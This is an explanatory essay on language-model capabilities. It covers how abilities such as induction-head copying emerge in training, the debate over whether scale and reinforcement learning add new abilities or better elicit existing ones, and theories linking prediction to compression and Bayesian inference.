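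This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, because the researchers changed the attention patterns and the ability appeared. But they chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used in the final test, which makes a large effect more likely. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped, on average, nearly five times as much as chance would predict, though two sets of 16 typically shared only about six heads. Patching one place at a time can also miss some interactions between parts, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows.

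### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani's team also built a task that has one. The input is a row of random 0s and 1s. For each output, the model must work out whether a fixed set of input positions, which it isn't told, contains an odd number of 1s. If the row is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the set is the first, third and fourth positions, there are three 1s, so the answer is "odd".

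A model that uses only two of the three correct positions still has an even chance of being right, because the third bit can flip the answer. Training therefore provides little useful signal until the model uses the whole set. With rows of 16 bits and sets of three, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. Each step came when the model learned the correct set for one output, and the order in which it learned the sets varied with the random seed.

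Whether the models learned anything depended on the length of the row and the size of the set. With 8 bits, they learned sets of every size. With 16, they struggled when the set contained about half the bits. With 32, they almost always failed to learn within 10,000 training steps, except when the set was a single bit or the whole row. The number of possible sets gives a rough idea of why. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 4,960 ways to choose 3 out of 32, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

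"Unlearnable" here means that this kind of model didn't learn the task in the time allowed. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct positions, a model learned a 16-bit version in under 1,000 steps. Without that help, it had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. The arithmetic was easy once the model used the right bits. Adding more attention heads also helped, possibly because each head searches separately for a useful pattern, and this may partly explain why larger models learn such tasks sooner. However, extra layers made this task harder, so whether more parameters help depends on where they are added.

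Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out mathematically why the loss should stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. Suppose only one token out of 500 matters. If an attention head weights all 500 equally, that token supplies 1/500 of the head's output, so the model learns very slowly how to use it. Until the model has learned this, giving the token more weight hardly improves the prediction. Once the model gets a little better at either using the token or attending to it, each improvement speeds up the other, and the loss falls quickly.

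Learning was abrupt in these experiments, but its timing followed a regular formula. In the simplified model, the flat period is almost proportional to sequence length. In a small standard transformer, doubling the sequence length made the flat period about 1.7 times as long, and repeating the relevant token within the sequence made the period shorter.

### Random across runs, but partly predictable

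A similar formula exists for induction heads in models trained on real text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates to the model's parameters. B is the batch size, meaning the number of passages that the model processes before each update, and C is the context length, the number of tokens in each passage. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000.

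| Passages per update | Tokens per passage | Predicted updates | Predicted training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger batches, the change happens after fewer updates, but the model has read more text by then. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by batch size and context length, so part of the match comes from settings that were already known. A better test is to fit the formula to 80 percent of the 35 models and predict the number of updates for the rest. In this test, the formula mostly explained between 80 and 90 percent of the variation. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated the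 training with two more random seeds for six combinations of the two settings, and the timing hardly changed.

Induction heads form only if the training text repeats pairs of tokens often enough and the first token of a pair predicts the second fairly reliably. In one set of experiments, 10 percent of tokens repeated an earlier token. Induction heads formed when the repeated token was followed by the same token as before at least 30 percent of the time, but not when this happened only 10 or 20 percent of the time.

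These results separate three properties that people often group under "emergence": suddenness, unpredictability and variation between seeds. Induction heads form suddenly, but at a time that researchers can predict and that varies little between seeds. Pythia's copying ability also appears suddenly, but its timing varies greatly between seeds, and some small models never gain it. Nobody can predict whether a particular small model will learn to copy the string, but researchers can estimate the probability from repeated runs, and it rises with model size.

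Size affects the copying task but not when induction heads appear, even though the task appears to use such heads. This is probably because a model can have a component without using it reliably on a given prompt. Baherwani's team found that even their smaller models learned to repeat a single word early in training, while copying the last item of a longer string could come much later.

### What this changes in the dispute over emergence

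The findings count against the view that every jump comes from the choice of score. In these experiments the jumps remain under continuous scores, and in Pythia they coincide with a change inside the model. When researchers make that change by hand, the model shows the ability. The jumps are compatible with the smooth fall in average loss if, as Michaud's theory proposes, a model learns many separate skills at different times.

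They also weaken the idea that an ability appears at a particular model size. The curves that started the dispute came from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which were far too expensive to train repeatedly. A jump at 13 billion parameters may mean that smaller models can't learn the task, or that the smaller model in that series failed to learn it by chance. A useful forecast would need to estimate both the probability that a run learns the task and how well a successful run performs. This may partly explain why van Adrichem's forecasts became much less accurate when most model sizes had only one training run. If a developer trains a flagship model only once, even a perfect estimate of the probability leaves the result uncertain unless that probability is close to 0 or 1.

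The main weakness of this evidence is that the models are small. The largest one in the patching experiments has 410 million parameters, about 1/2,400 as many as the largest open models, and the tasks were simple. If success becomes more reliable with size, current models should learn such tasks in nearly every run. Chance might still affect whether they learn the hardest things they can do, but nobody has published repeated full training runs of models that large.

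The closest evidence comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which followed single training runs of open models, including the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo3. One test gives the model a series of additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then one whose answer breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, and the team found similar swings when it compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.

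The OLMo3 results show that a model can lose an ability after gaining it, even late in training. Baherwani's team had assumed that a model keeps its abilities, and this held for the tasks they tested in much smaller models. The larger OLMo3 model was misled by such patterns less consistently than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it still wasn't reliable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general procedures and simpler copying procedures compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data can affect which one the model uses. They measured the models' answers but not their attention patterns, so it is still unknown whether the swings come from the kind of internal change that Baherwani's team found in Pythia.

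## Whether larger models can do more or only show it more readily

The larger OLMo3 model could probably still add during the brief period when it failed its arithmetic test.

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what a speaker is able to do, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. For a language model, competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does with a particular prompt, method of choosing tokens and length limit. Elicitation means using prompts or light training to get a model to show an ability it already has.

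Researchers who compare models of different sizes usually give them all the same prompt. That seems fair, but a larger model may be better at working out what the prompt asks for. Suppose two models score as follows:

| Model | Attempts the intended task | Right when it attempts it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Larger | 90% | 85% | 76.5% |

The score nearly doubles, although the larger model is only five points better at the task itself.

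### The argument that scale mostly removes noise

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, written about GPT-3, nostalgebraist (2021) accepted most of the scaling hypothesis, agreeing that loss would keep falling with more data and computing power and that a model that predicted all text perfectly would need a large share of human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubted that models were becoming more capable fast enough for this to matter. On this view, scale mostly "de-noises" abilities already visible in small models, making them more robust and easier to reach, without adding new ones.

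Part of the argument comes from the loss formula. Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling the probability of a correct token reduces the loss by 0.69 nats, whether the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore pushes a model to become passable at everything before it excels at any one thing. If so, small models should already do a little of whatever large ones do well, and improvement should be gradual. But the formula is weak evidence for gradual learning, because it gives the value of an improvement and not how hard the improvement is to find. The attention patterns in the Pythia models, for example, were hard to find and then appeared abruptly.

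Prompting can underestimate what a model of any size can do. An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end, but a base model has no such incentive to give the right answer, because it is trained to continue text as the writer would, mistakes included. Prompting can also overestimate how much scale improves a model's ability to do a task. Larger models get better at inferring the task from the prompt as well as at doing it, and people attribute the whole gain to doing it better.

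nostalgebraist preferred to train a model briefly on the task, which removes the guesswork. The GPT-3 paper already contained a comparison of this kind. It set GPT-3, prompted with 10 to 100 examples, against BERT-Large, an older Google model that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. BERT-Large did about as well on most tasks with about a five-hundredth of the parameters. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores showed, nostalgebraist argued, or the extra parameters had added very little.

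This comparison shows that the tasks didn't require a model of GPT-3's size. It is weaker evidence that BERT-Large already had the abilities, since that model usually trained on many more than 100 examples and may have learned something from them. nostalgebraist replied that fine-tuning works nearly as well when researchers adjust only the bias terms, a small set of constants in the network. That looks more like amplifying something the model already recognises than teaching it a new skill.

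The same doubt applies to GPT-3's failure to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a failure that nostalgebraist blamed on a poor prompt. PaLM's later success doesn't resolve this doubt, because a larger model might have coped better with an unclear prompt.

### What the examples in a prompt do

The pseudonymous researcher janus tested this on translation from French to English, where GPT-3 had scored better with more examples. According to nostalgebraist, janus found that when GPT-3 failed with no examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation and had instead produced a blank line or another French phrase. The usual translation score is an average over many sentences, so a mixture of excellent translations and blank lines can get the same score as uniformly mediocre translations.

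When janus wrote a clearer prompt, extra examples stopped helping. A single example could even hurt performance, because GPT-3 sometimes treated its content as relevant to the next sentence. Larger models also achieved a bigger share of their final performance with the instruction alone. It is more plausible that GPT-3 could already translate and the examples mostly indicated the task than that it learned French from a hundred sentences.

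Another of janus's experiments shows how far a prompt can matter with the weights unchanged. GPT-3 had to sort lists of five whole numbers, and janus reports these results:

| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Description in ordinary English, no examples | 28% |
| Ten worked examples | 50% |
| Written like Python code and its documentation, no examples | 76% |

The code-style prompt didn't explain how to sort. A researcher who tried only the English description would have underestimated GPT-3 by 48 points. But janus didn't conclude that the model had one sorting skill that good prompts uncover, because GPT-3 might have used different and worse methods under the other prompts. janus also thought that GPT-3 could sometimes learn from its prompt, such as when it picks up a character's personality from a story.

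### What small models know about presidents

An OpenAI chart seemed to show a clear case of larger models knowing something that smaller ones did not. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, models with about 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" to both, while models with about 3 billion got the order right.

nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a chronological list of presidents with their dates in office instead, and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the first token of each new name. The smaller models gave every name a low probability, but the right one was often among their ten most likely. By this measure, knowledge of the order improved gradually and had begun well before 3 billion parameters.

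This measure is generous, however, because several presidents share a first name, such as James or John, and a model could put the right token in its top ten by knowing which names are common among presidents. The list also supplied all the earlier names. The experiment shows that the question-and-answer format hid some knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge was about the order of the presidents.

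nostalgebraist published the post as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it. Two corrections matter most. The post had said that nobody knew what GPT-3-style models could do under better testing. In fact, researchers had already published P-tuning, which trains a prompt made of numbers instead of words, and it made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. That supports the claim that ordinary prompts understate ability. The other correction goes against the argument. nostalgebraist had known of only one ability, arithmetic, that appeared suddenly with scale, but early results from BIG-Bench included two tasks that jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

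### Why reliability can amount to a new ability

Branwen judged progress by how much output a person had to discard. With the largest GPT-2, Branwen read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth keeping, and with GPT-3 about five, or perhaps three. nostalgebraist accepted that the ratio had improved but thought it didn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test may know half the material, or may know all of it and make unpredictable slips. People's mistakes usually come from not knowing the material, but GPT-3's often resembled unpredictable slips, as when it wrote a film summary in which a character died and later turned up alive.

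janus replied that fewer slips can change what a system is good for. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets 90 percent of tokens acceptably right finishes about one attempt in 38,000. At 99 percent it finishes more than a third of its attempts, and at 99.9 percent about nine in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues later used the same arithmetic to argue that some sudden gains are illusions of scoring. For janus it was a reason to expect sudden gains in practice. A base model also has no way to delete a bad token, and it treats its own mistakes as part of the text to continue.

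nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument and thought it partly right. Writing a page of ordinary prose also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly with scale. A clumsy word doesn't usually ruin a page, and even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. The arithmetic produces a jump only when a model's success rate per step passes through a fairly narrow range, and where that range lies depends on the length of the task.

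So nostalgebraist and janus disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. A larger model could make the same kinds of mistake less often, as nostalgebraist argued, and this could turn an unusable system into a useful one, as janus argued. Willison (2026) later felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, had improved only incrementally but crossed an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder problems became feasible. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits janus's argument.

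### How the 2021 forecast turned out

nostalgebraist expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it".

The first part of the forecast was right, but the last part was wrong. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and nobody could have found such proofs by reading through enough GPT-3 samples. But the forecast was about making language models larger, and developers have changed much else since 2021.

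Pretraining accounts for some of the progress. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, outscored GPT-4o and predicted text better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so recent base models should be considerably stronger than the ones behind the first reasoning models. No public test compares these base models with GPT-3 under equally good elicitation, which is the comparison the 2021 argument requires.

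Post-training contributed a great deal too. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ordinary instruction training also removed most of the guesswork that concerned nostalgebraist, since a chat model nearly always attempts the task the user names.

The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of post-training, because reinforcement learning taught models to use longer reasoning well. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, allow a rough comparison on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. Using 100 times as much computing power per answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The model in both charts had already had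 some reinforcement learning, so they can't show what a base model would have gained from longer reasoning alone.

In the same 2021 exchange, nostalgebraist gave a reason for expecting little from language models by themselves. Human reasoning seemed to involve one process that produces ideas and another that rejects most of them, while GPT-3 couldn't take anything back. nostalgebraist expected that a larger system built around the model would have to supply the second process. Current reasoning models do much of this checking in their own output, where they write a draft, question it and start again. nostalgebraist identified the problem well, but the same kind of network could do the checking once developers trained it to.

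### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

The 2021 dispute has recurred over whether this later training adds ability or brings out ability the model already has. Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code, whereas Pachocki thinks the later methods mostly harness what pretraining produced.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then its chance of at least one success is

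pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first 10 percent of the time and the second problem 1 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 37% | 82% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

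The trained model's pass@1 is eight times the base model's, but the base model solves more of the test in 100 tries. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model answers correctly, while pass@k at large k measures how often at least one of its k answers is correct. Pass@k at large k is closer to a measure of competence, though a high score is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the hundred answers is right.

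Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models had learned from automatic checks of their final answers. They were ahead at small k, and the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. In one experiment, the team followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

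| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its correct solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise scores at every k.

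Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64 percent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of the base model's 25 rare successes included at least one valid solution. On the AIME, five of the six they could judge did, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. Results were similar on coding problems, where a program must pass a set of tests and is nearly impossible to guess.

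The claim that base models catch up with trained models is better supported than the claim that they overtake them. When Yue's team compared six training algorithms, all six trained models were still 0.2 to 1.2 points ahead of the base model after 256 tries on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. Scores were above 96 percent, so neither side could have led by much.

### A few borrowed words

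Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where the improvement occurs. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model alongside a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model generated the answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the token from the trained model instead. This happened for about 4 percent of tokens.

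| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution. In a separate run, just making it begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain, which looks like pure elicitation. But most of the gain came from later choices, which simple rules didn't reproduce. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell by more than half.

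The gain from using the trained model's choices in a few places doesn't show that the ability was already in the base model. A chess player who borrowed a grandmaster's choice on one move in 25 would also win more games, and knowing which move to play at the critical moment is a large part of being good at chess. Using the base model's own most probable token at the same places gave less than a third of the benefit that the trained model's later choices had added. The trained model therefore had an ability that the base model didn't reliably use.

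The hybrid's result at 256 tries also shows a limit of pass@k. Training had made the model's answers less varied, which lowers its score at large k even if each of its choices has improved. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trained model's own pass@256 therefore doesn't measure everything it has learned. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model was not.

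### When training goes beyond the base model

A stronger reply to Yue would be a task that the base model never solves and the trained model does. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such cases in some difficult families of problems, where the base model's pass@k was zero. When training rewarded partial progress first and only complete success later, the models went abruptly from failure to mastery. With easier problems or weaker training, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing skills. The new strategies carried over to recombined problems but not to ones that needed a different approach.

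Other replies concern combinations of skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training, models solved problems with more numbers than those in training, and problems that required new arrangements of steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of three operations and tested them on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on whole chains raised their score by 37.8 points, to 42.6 percent. The same amount of training on single operations raised it by only 10 points.

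*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others, then tested them on problems made from three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. The improvement extended to longer combinations than any in that stage of training. But the model trained on the original problems could already solve some of these combinations, so Yue's team could call the improvement sharpening.

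The most recent evidence supports Yue. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned a model on one-step programs, then used reinforcement learning to try to get it to write two-step programs. The model solved at most 1 percent of the tasks in 64 tries. When the fine-tuning also included 100 two-step examples, the model solved 20.4 percent before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added 2.1 points at 64 tries and nothing detectable at 512.

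These results conflict less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes produces. Yue's team sampled eight answers per problem at each step. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance that any of the eight is right is 0.8 percent, so training will nearly always have no correct answer to reward. Rewarding partial progress, or training on a series of easier problems, can lead a model towards solutions it would otherwise almost never reach. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus, that training sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

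Yue and colleagues' conclusion is therefore sound for the training they examined, which was short and gave models a single attempt at each answer before checking it. It shouldn't be extended to the leading companies' models, which have had far more reinforcement learning, often on long tasks with many rounds of feedback. They left open whether models trained for longer would overtake the base model.

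### How to tell a new ability from better elicitation

Long tasks make pass@k hard to interpret as a test of competence. A base model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would need about 26,000 tries for an even chance of completing 100 steps in a row. For 1,000 steps, its chance of success on one try is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Its pass@k would be zero at any feasible number of tries, although it could do every step. A zero can therefore mean that a model lacks a skill or that it isn't reliable enough to repeat it many times in a row.

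Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by also scoring individual steps. They could give the base model a correct partial solution, ask only for the next step, and repeat this throughout the task. If the base model usually succeeds, later training has mainly improved its reliability. If it fails at the same step however often it tries, and the trained model succeeds there, the training has probably added an ability.

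Finding out what the base model can do also requires trying many prompts, including ones with worked examples, and fine-tuning it lightly on a few cases. To check that the fine-tuning isn't teaching the skill, researchers could fine-tune a network of the same design with random weights, or a much weaker base model, on the same examples. If these learn the task just as well, success after fine-tuning is only weak evidence of what the original model could already do.

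The best evidence for a new ability would be a trained model that solves problems needing the same skill as those in its training but looking different, while the base model still fails under every reasonable form of elicitation. *RL Grokking Recipe* comes closest to providing this evidence, since its trained model solved problems the base model never did and showed some transfer to new combinations. Outsiders can't run such a test on the largest commercial models because the companies don't release the base models.

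## Why predicting text might produce general ability

Base models are trained only to predict text, yet they can solve some competition mathematics problems. Theorists have offered several possible explanations. One is that a good predictor is also a good compressor, and the best way to compress a large body of text is to find the rules behind it. Another is that predicting a text well can require working out what produced it, and a third is that a model that predicts single tokens accurately enough must also write coherent passages. Each argument relies on assumptions that real training may not meet, and none establishes what a model will do with text unlike its training data.

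### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Pachocki's case for loss as a measure of intelligence starts from the link between prediction and compression. The usual way to turn a predictor into a compressor is arithmetic coding, in which the sender and receiver both have the same model. Suppose the message is "the cat", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and then "cat" a probability of 0.25.

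1. The sender divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. "The" gets the range from 0 to 0.5.
2. The sender divides this range among the possible second tokens in the same way. If one other token with a probability of 0.25 comes before "cat" in the list, "cat" gets the range from 0.125 to 0.25.
3. In binary, every number in that range begins 0.001, so the sender transmits the digits 001.
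4. The receiver runs the model, makes the same divisions and reads off the tokens whose ranges contain the number.

The message takes three bits, which is exactly the model's total loss on the two tokens. For longer messages, the code is at most two bits longer than the total loss.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla in this way on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text. The table gives each compressed size as a share of the original.

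| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Specialised programs (PNG for images, FLAC for speech) | – | 58.5% | 30.3% |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech. With either set of figures, Chinchilla beat programs designed for those kinds of data, while the small transformer more than doubled the size of the files. Chinchilla's weights didn't change during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities of each image or recording from the earlier part of the same 2,048-byte piece. But neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so good compression here doesn't require recognising what a picture shows.

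These figures leave out the size of the compressor. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, or 140 times as much as the file it was compressing. A fairer comparison is with the text it trained on, which was 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 5.6 terabytes at about four bytes each. With the loss that Hoffmann's formula gives, Chinchilla could encode that text in about 490 gigabytes. Adding the parameters brings the total to 630 gigabytes, or 11 percent of the original size. Larger models have since done better. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, cite about 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 on a varied collection of text, or 7 percent of the original size, not counting the parameters.

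### Why a rule is cheaper than its instances

Compression matters for general ability because a rule usually takes less space than a list of the cases it covers. Suppose a text contains 10,000 different sums of two three-digit numbers. The answers lie between 200 and 1,998, so each takes about 10.8 bits to store, and all of them take about 108,000. A program that adds might be 100 characters long, or 800 bits. It takes less space than the list once there are about 75 sums, and it can also compute sums that never appeared in the text.

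The rule still takes fewer bits if the text contains mistakes. If 1 percent of the answers are wrong, the program needs a list of 100 exceptions. Each takes about 24 bits, 13 for its position and 11 for the wrong answer, so the rule and its exceptions come to 3,200 bits. Statisticians call such a total the description length of the data. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the explanation with the smallest total.

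Delétang and colleagues also describe a theoretical extreme of this idea, the Solomonoff predictor, which no computer can run. It averages the predictions of every possible program, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Its total loss on any text can exceed that of any given program by at most that program's length in bits. If an 800-bit program captures the sums, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most 800 bits higher than that program's, however long the text is.

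### Why training may not find the best compressor

Description length is the length of the model plus the number of bits needed to encode the text for a receiver who already has the model. A language model's training loss measures only the second part. A network with room to store the answers to 10,000 sums can therefore reach the same loss on those sums by memorising the answers as by learning to add.

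Training on new text does favour the rule, because stored answers don't help with a sum that the model hasn't seen. The sender wouldn't have to transmit the parameters at all, because the receiver could train an identical network on each piece of text as it arrived. The total message length would be the sum of the losses over training, plus the length of a short training program. A network that learns to add early would give a shorter message than one that goes on storing answers. Learning the rule would therefore be rewarded, but training still has to find it.

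In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an example of training that doesn't. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the whole rule. They trained language models to take a random starting row and predict the row 48 steps later.

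| Automaton | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Rule 15 | The model soon predicted the result almost perfectly |
| Rule 30 | The model made no progress |
| Rule 54 | The model kept improving slowly |

The shortest programs for the three automata are about the same length, and an ordinary computer can run any of them exactly. A predictor with unlimited computing power could predict all three about equally easily, but to a network with limited computing power, rule 30's output looks like random noise. Baherwani's small transformers similarly failed to learn simple odd-or-even rules over long rows of bits. The compression argument therefore gives a reason to expect a network to learn general rules only where training can find them and the network can carry them out.

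A model can also overfit by compressing its training text too well. Badger and Neligeorge estimated how unpredictable each training token was, then trained small models to bring their loss on each token close to that estimate but not below it. These models predicted new text better than models trained without this limit.

### Working out what produced a text

Finzi and colleagues quote a well-known example from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in which a murder mystery finally names the criminal. A model that gives the right name a high probability must have used the clues, but the writer may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. Prediction can therefore require reasoning that the writer never did, which is a good reply to the idea that a model trained to match human text can learn only what people did to produce it.

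The example makes the reward for reasoning look larger than it is. If there are eight suspects, a model that guesses at random has a loss of three bits on the name. At Chinchilla's level of loss, the total for a novel of 100,000 tokens is about 280,000 bits, so solving the mystery would reduce it by only about a thousandth of a percent. Solving it would also help predict some other tokens, but learning names, grammar and style reduces the loss far more.

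The general idea has a simple mathematical form. A predictor considers several hypotheses, *h*, about what produced the text, and averages their predictions. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives it as a sum:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, h) · p(h | text)

The last factor is the probability of each hypothesis given the text so far. Bayes' rule raises this probability for hypotheses that predicted the text well and lowers it for the others. If the hypotheses and their starting probabilities are correct, no other predictor has a lower expected loss.

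Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One lands heads 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Every head multiplies the odds that it is the 80 percent coin by four, and every tail divides them by four.

| Tosses so far | Probability of the 80 percent coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| H | 80% | 68% |
| H, H | 94.1% | 76.5% |
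| H, H, H | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| H, H, H, T | 94.1% | 76.5% |

The predictor is not told which coin is being tossed, but to predict the tosses as well as possible, it must behave as if it were working this out.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from these two coins, and its predictions closely matched the Bayesian ones. They trained another on coins with every possible bias. When they tested both on the two original coins, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so training on only two coins helped the transformer almost exactly as much as knowing there are only two coins helps a Bayesian predictor.

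Harder sources needed larger models. In one experiment, each token stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently, and the code linking tokens to pairs was different in every sequence. Two-layer models did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pairs, but eight-layer models with more training came within about 0.002 bits per token of the best possible prediction.

### Learning from a prompt as inference

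*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to few-shot prompts. One example is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Biographies often give a name followed by a nationality, so a model that has learned to recognise biographies can infer the pattern and continue with "Polish". On this account, the examples help the model identify a kind of text it already knows rather than teach it a new skill. This would also explain why examples with wrong answers can still help.

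However, the prompt jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, which a real biography wouldn't do. Xie and colleagues proved that the model will still identify the right pattern, given enough examples, if each example provides more evidence about the pattern than the jumps between examples take away. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence. The proof assumes that a fairly simple random process generated the training text, that the model has learned the probabilities of this text exactly, and that the pattern in the prompt was among those in training.

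They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five hidden patterns. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples. When the training text had only one pattern, this ability didn't develop. Networks trained on all five patterns failed on prompts that followed new patterns. This suggests that the ability comes from having to work out which pattern a document follows, and that it doesn't extend to patterns absent from training.

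Later experiments support the Bayesian account in small models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that the models' predictions closely match exact Bayesian ones, with errors that grow gradually on sequences longer than those in training. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer tested on sequences twice as long as those in training behaved as if each observation counted about half as much. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) altered the internal representations that seemed to carry the evidence, and the models' predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. This change is better evidence that the models use a Bayesian procedure than matching predictions alone.

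The evidence from commercial models is weaker. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used a test that works for any data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. After two heads, the Bayesian predictor in the table gives heads a probability of 76.5 percent. If it then invents the next toss, its forecast of heads for the following one will be 79.1 percent after a head and 68 percent after a tail. Weighted by how often it invents each result, these forecasts still average 76.5 percent, as they should, because an invented toss carries no information about the coin.

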